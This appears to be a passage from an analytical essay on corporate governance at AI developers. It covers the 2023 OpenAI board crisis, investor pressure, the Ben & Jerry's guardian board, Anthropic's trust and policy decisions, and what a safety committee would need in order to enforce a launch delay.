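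Fried and Reiter think safety played at least some part in the directors' decision to fire Altman. They rely on press reports that the directors thought he was selling products too hastily, and that he had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic. They accept that the directors may have had other motives. Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit points mostly to concerns about Altman's honesty. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and Quartz (2026) reports that he gathered evidence of what he called a pattern of deception. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's concern that Altman told different people opposite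 things.

A board responsible for safety still needs management to be honest with it. Fried and Reiter cite a report that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. A board in that position could not order the three-month delay, because the model would already be public.

### What the board could not carry through

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it lacked the employees' cooperation. Many employees held financial interests in the business under agreements that put the mission ahead of those interests. These agreements could prevent employees from suing over lost profits but left them free to resign.

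If the staff had all gone to Microsoft, they would have built much the same systems inside an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's existing technology. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had imploded. A director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in, so the reversal does not prove that the directors put investors' money first.

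The board also used its power badly. According to OpenAI's summary, it acted in a hurry, without warning the main stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to its concerns. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons. The board might have kept more senior staff on its side by showing them its evidence first. That might not have persuaded everyone, since Murati shared the complaint about Altman's honesty and still signed the letter to bring him back.

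A three-month delay is much less provocative than firing a popular chief executive. Everyone keeps their job and most of their equity, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has since delayed models without any public revolt. But directors considering a long and costly delay will remember that employees and investors once forced out most of a board, and that Altman and Nadella exchanged texts about who should join the new one. Fried and Reiter doubt that the present directors will use their powers drastically soon. OpenAI presumably chose them partly because it expected them to behave differently from the previous board, and its engineers could still take a blocked project to a competitor.

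### Money with conditions

Investors can also pressure a board without a public confrontation, because a company that needs their money may have to change its structure to get it. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to Ebrahim, that money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional business in which investors could own shares without a cap on their profits. Fried and Reiter add that SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a for-profit corporation without the cap.

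These terms made it expensive to keep the old structure. A company has to repay its lenders, whereas equity investors share its losses. If the nonprofit's board had refused to convert, OpenAI would have owed $6.6 billion that it had raised to spend. The investors did not need a board seat or a lawsuit to get this leverage, because OpenAI accepted the condition when it took the money.

OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in the restructuring of October 2025, and SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment about two months later. The nonprofit kept control because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it, and they could do so because they did not need the money.

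OpenAI may face the same kind of bargaining again. In Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fried says he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement should its structure prevent it from going public at a reasonable valuation. An attorney general who refused would have to defend the SSC's powers against everyone who expected to profit from the offering.

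### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Fried and Reiter use the word "guardians" for people who appoint their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Most critics of such arrangements expect the guardians to do too little. Nobody can reward guardians for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure how well they do it. Meanwhile investors, business partners, founders and employees with equity all press for growth, and the guardians eventually yield.

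Fried and Reiter agree that the people in control may give in to commercial pressure, but they emphasise the opposite danger. Guardians of a company's mission who answer to nobody may pursue it too far, harming investors and defeating the mission itself. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the only company they know of that had such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to protect the company's social mission. Nine of the eleven seats on the subsidiary's board went to independent directors who chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements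 private. According to the board, its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, because it did not want its ice cream sold in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The chief executive also promised that the brand would stay in Israel under another arrangement, and the board publicly disowned the statement. Israeli law did not let Zinger sell in some places and refuse to sell in others. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him, against the board's wishes, by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories it controls.

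Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever twice. In December 2025 Unilever completed the transfer of its ice cream brands to a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. They were challenging the term limit and the code in court when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026.

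The dispute's cost to Unilever's investors is hard to establish. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results then. Gioino's figure of $20 billion to $26 billion covers the following months, when even more other factors could have affected the share price. Fried discloses that he has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

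The case shows that guardians can defeat their own purpose, but it is weaker evidence that the directors had too much power. They could announce a boycott but did not run the business, so Unilever got around them by transferring the Israeli operation. With more power they might have stopped the sales, at a greater cost to Unilever. Magnum's term limit also casts doubt on the claim that investors had no way to remove the directors. Fried and Reiter reply that the limit may be unlawful, and that for more than four years everyone had acted as though the directors were unaccountable.

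OpenAI is their second example. They argue that its board endangered investors in 2023 and probably made the company less safe, since Altman stayed while most of the directors, and later Sutskever and Murati, left. But if the board dismissed Altman mainly because it didn't trust him, the episode was a failed personnel decision more than a failed safety measure, though it still shows how badly a board can damage its own position.

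Charitable organizations control some large listed companies without the trouble seen at Ben & Jerry's. A trust that supports a school controls Hershey, and a foundation that funds medical research controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter explain that these controllers depend on the company's profits for their own work, so they rarely want to sacrifice them. The OpenAI Foundation has some of the same incentive, because it pays for its charitable work out of its stake in the business. That makes similar trouble less likely at OpenAI, but it also makes the Foundation less likely to order an expensive delay.

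### Letting investors dismiss the guardians

Fried and Reiter prefer the design that Anthropic chose in 2023, in which a supermajority of stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid unreasonable decisions. They think a supermajority would be unlikely to use this override if humanity really were in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. They concede that the override weakens the trustees' power to pursue the mission and makes them more likely to do too little.

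That concession is more damaging than they suggest, because the override is likely to fail the public when it is most needed. In the invented example, the $4 billion delay is worthwhile for the world if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 0.8 percentage points. The developer's owners would bear only a tenth of the damage, so the delay is worthwhile for them only if it lowers the probability by at least eight points. If it would lower the probability by two points, investors who fully believed the safety report would still make money by dismissing the trustees.

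Investors with shares in many companies would bear more of the damage, so they would accept a delay at something below eight points. Some would also care about the victims. But the trustees must guess how investors would vote, and Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off when investors strongly dislike their plans. The override can therefore prevent a delay without a vote, and outsiders may never learn that the trustees considered a delay.

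Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic's stock offering, after which investors probably could no longer use the override without the founders.

A slower override would address much of the concern about Ben & Jerry's. The trust agreement could require a supermajority of investors to give a year's notice before dismissing the trustees, and keep any safety delay in force during that year. Investors could then remove trustees who had become preoccupied with an unrelated cause, but they could not use that power to undo a three-month launch delay. The trustees might still hesitate to delay a launch for fear of losing their positions, but because they own no stock, they would have less to lose than most people in the dispute.

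### Two decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic made two decisions in 2026 that test how its corporate structure works under commercial pressure. The first concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of more capable models. Anthropic had previously paused development of a model if it could be classified as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Fried and Reiter.

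Under a similar rule, the hypothetical developer's safety staff could get their delay while the company was clearly ahead and would lose the least business by waiting. The rule would no longer require a delay once a rival had a comparable model and customers could easily switch. A serious argument for such a rule is that a pause prevents less harm if the dangerous capability is already on sale elsewhere. But the earlier pledge was valuable mainly because it applied even when a pause would be expensive.

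Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition and do not mention the trust playing any part in it. Anthropic had made the pledge in a company policy, so it could drop the pledge without amending its charter, and the trust had no known veto over such policies. The directors elected by the trust could have opposed the change, but the trust itself had only three of a possible five trustees in January. Fried and Reiter also list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among the four directors the trust had elected by April, although the LessWrong author loops later placed her in a seat filled by common stockholders. If Fried and Reiter are right, the board majority elected by the trust that spring included one of the company's founders.

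Even if four of the seven directors were united, they could not have made every decision on their own. Before the public offering, certain matters could require the consent of either the director chosen by preferred stockholders or 61% of the board, and four directors made up only 57%. The agreement that listed those matters was not public.

In the second decision, by contrast, Anthropic refused Pentagon terms that would have removed its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it lost government business as a result. The refusal seems to owe more to Anthropic's management than to its corporate structure. Any Delaware company can turn down a customer, and its directors can defend the choice as good for its reputation. The trust's known powers do not include approving contracts. The refusal may have earned Anthropic some goodwill among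 employees and other customers, so the lost business probably overstates what it gave up.

Anthropic made both decisions with broadly the same structure and the same chief executive, so neither fully explains why it held firm in one case and not in the other. Refusing the Pentagon's terms lost Anthropic a customer but let it continue developing its models at full speed, whereas keeping the pledge to pause could have lost it its place among the leading developers. Its founders consider that place necessary for their influence on safety. Managers who believe this could sincerely accept losing a customer but not falling behind other developers.

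### What makes a power usable

A committee of part-time directors cannot check a safety report without people who know how to test a model. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded in November 2025, the litigator Tyler Whitmer argues that the SSC has real power, but that its four members might not have the courage to block a product worth billions. They are volunteers with no permanent staff, and he wants the committee to have dedicated, independent staff. The pay and equity of those staff should not depend on the company's growth, or they would be under the same pressure as the employees who threatened to leave in 2023.

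The committee must also receive bad news before the launch and be able to explain it afterwards. Sutskever had to gather his own evidence about the chief executive, and Altman says the board told him little except that he had been less than forthcoming. If every test result went to the committee automatically, it would not have to rely on the managers who wanted to launch. If it could also show those results to senior researchers, they would have more to judge than the word of a few directors.

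A committee that plans to resist the company needs a budget the company cannot cut. In their first lawsuit, Ben & Jerry's directors claimed that Unilever had refused to pay them. Unilever later stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, but said this was because the trustees had resisted an audit. The developer also needs enough cash to get through any delay the committee imposes. If it must raise money for computers during the delay, investors can refuse to provide it until the committee relents.

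Outside support makes it easier to resist commercial pressure. OpenAI's board acted alone in 2023 and had no powerful ally when Microsoft objected. The attorneys general had public support when they negotiated with OpenAI in 2025, and Whitmer credits campaigners with giving them the courage to challenge a rich opponent. Before ordering a long delay, a committee could brief regulators and find senior staff willing to defend the decision.

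Even a well-supported committee will hesitate if a delay hands customers to a competitor. Fried and Reiter warn that companies without guardians will rush to take any profitable opportunities the others give up. Suppose half of the developer's $4 billion loss from a three-month delay is business that would go to rivals. If every leading developer had to wait the same three months, the delay would cost this developer $2 billion. The owners themselves would then benefit if the delay lowered the risk by more than four percentage points, rather than the eight needed when the developer waits alone. One company's charter cannot make its rivals wait, so a shared delay would take legislation or an agreement among the developers.
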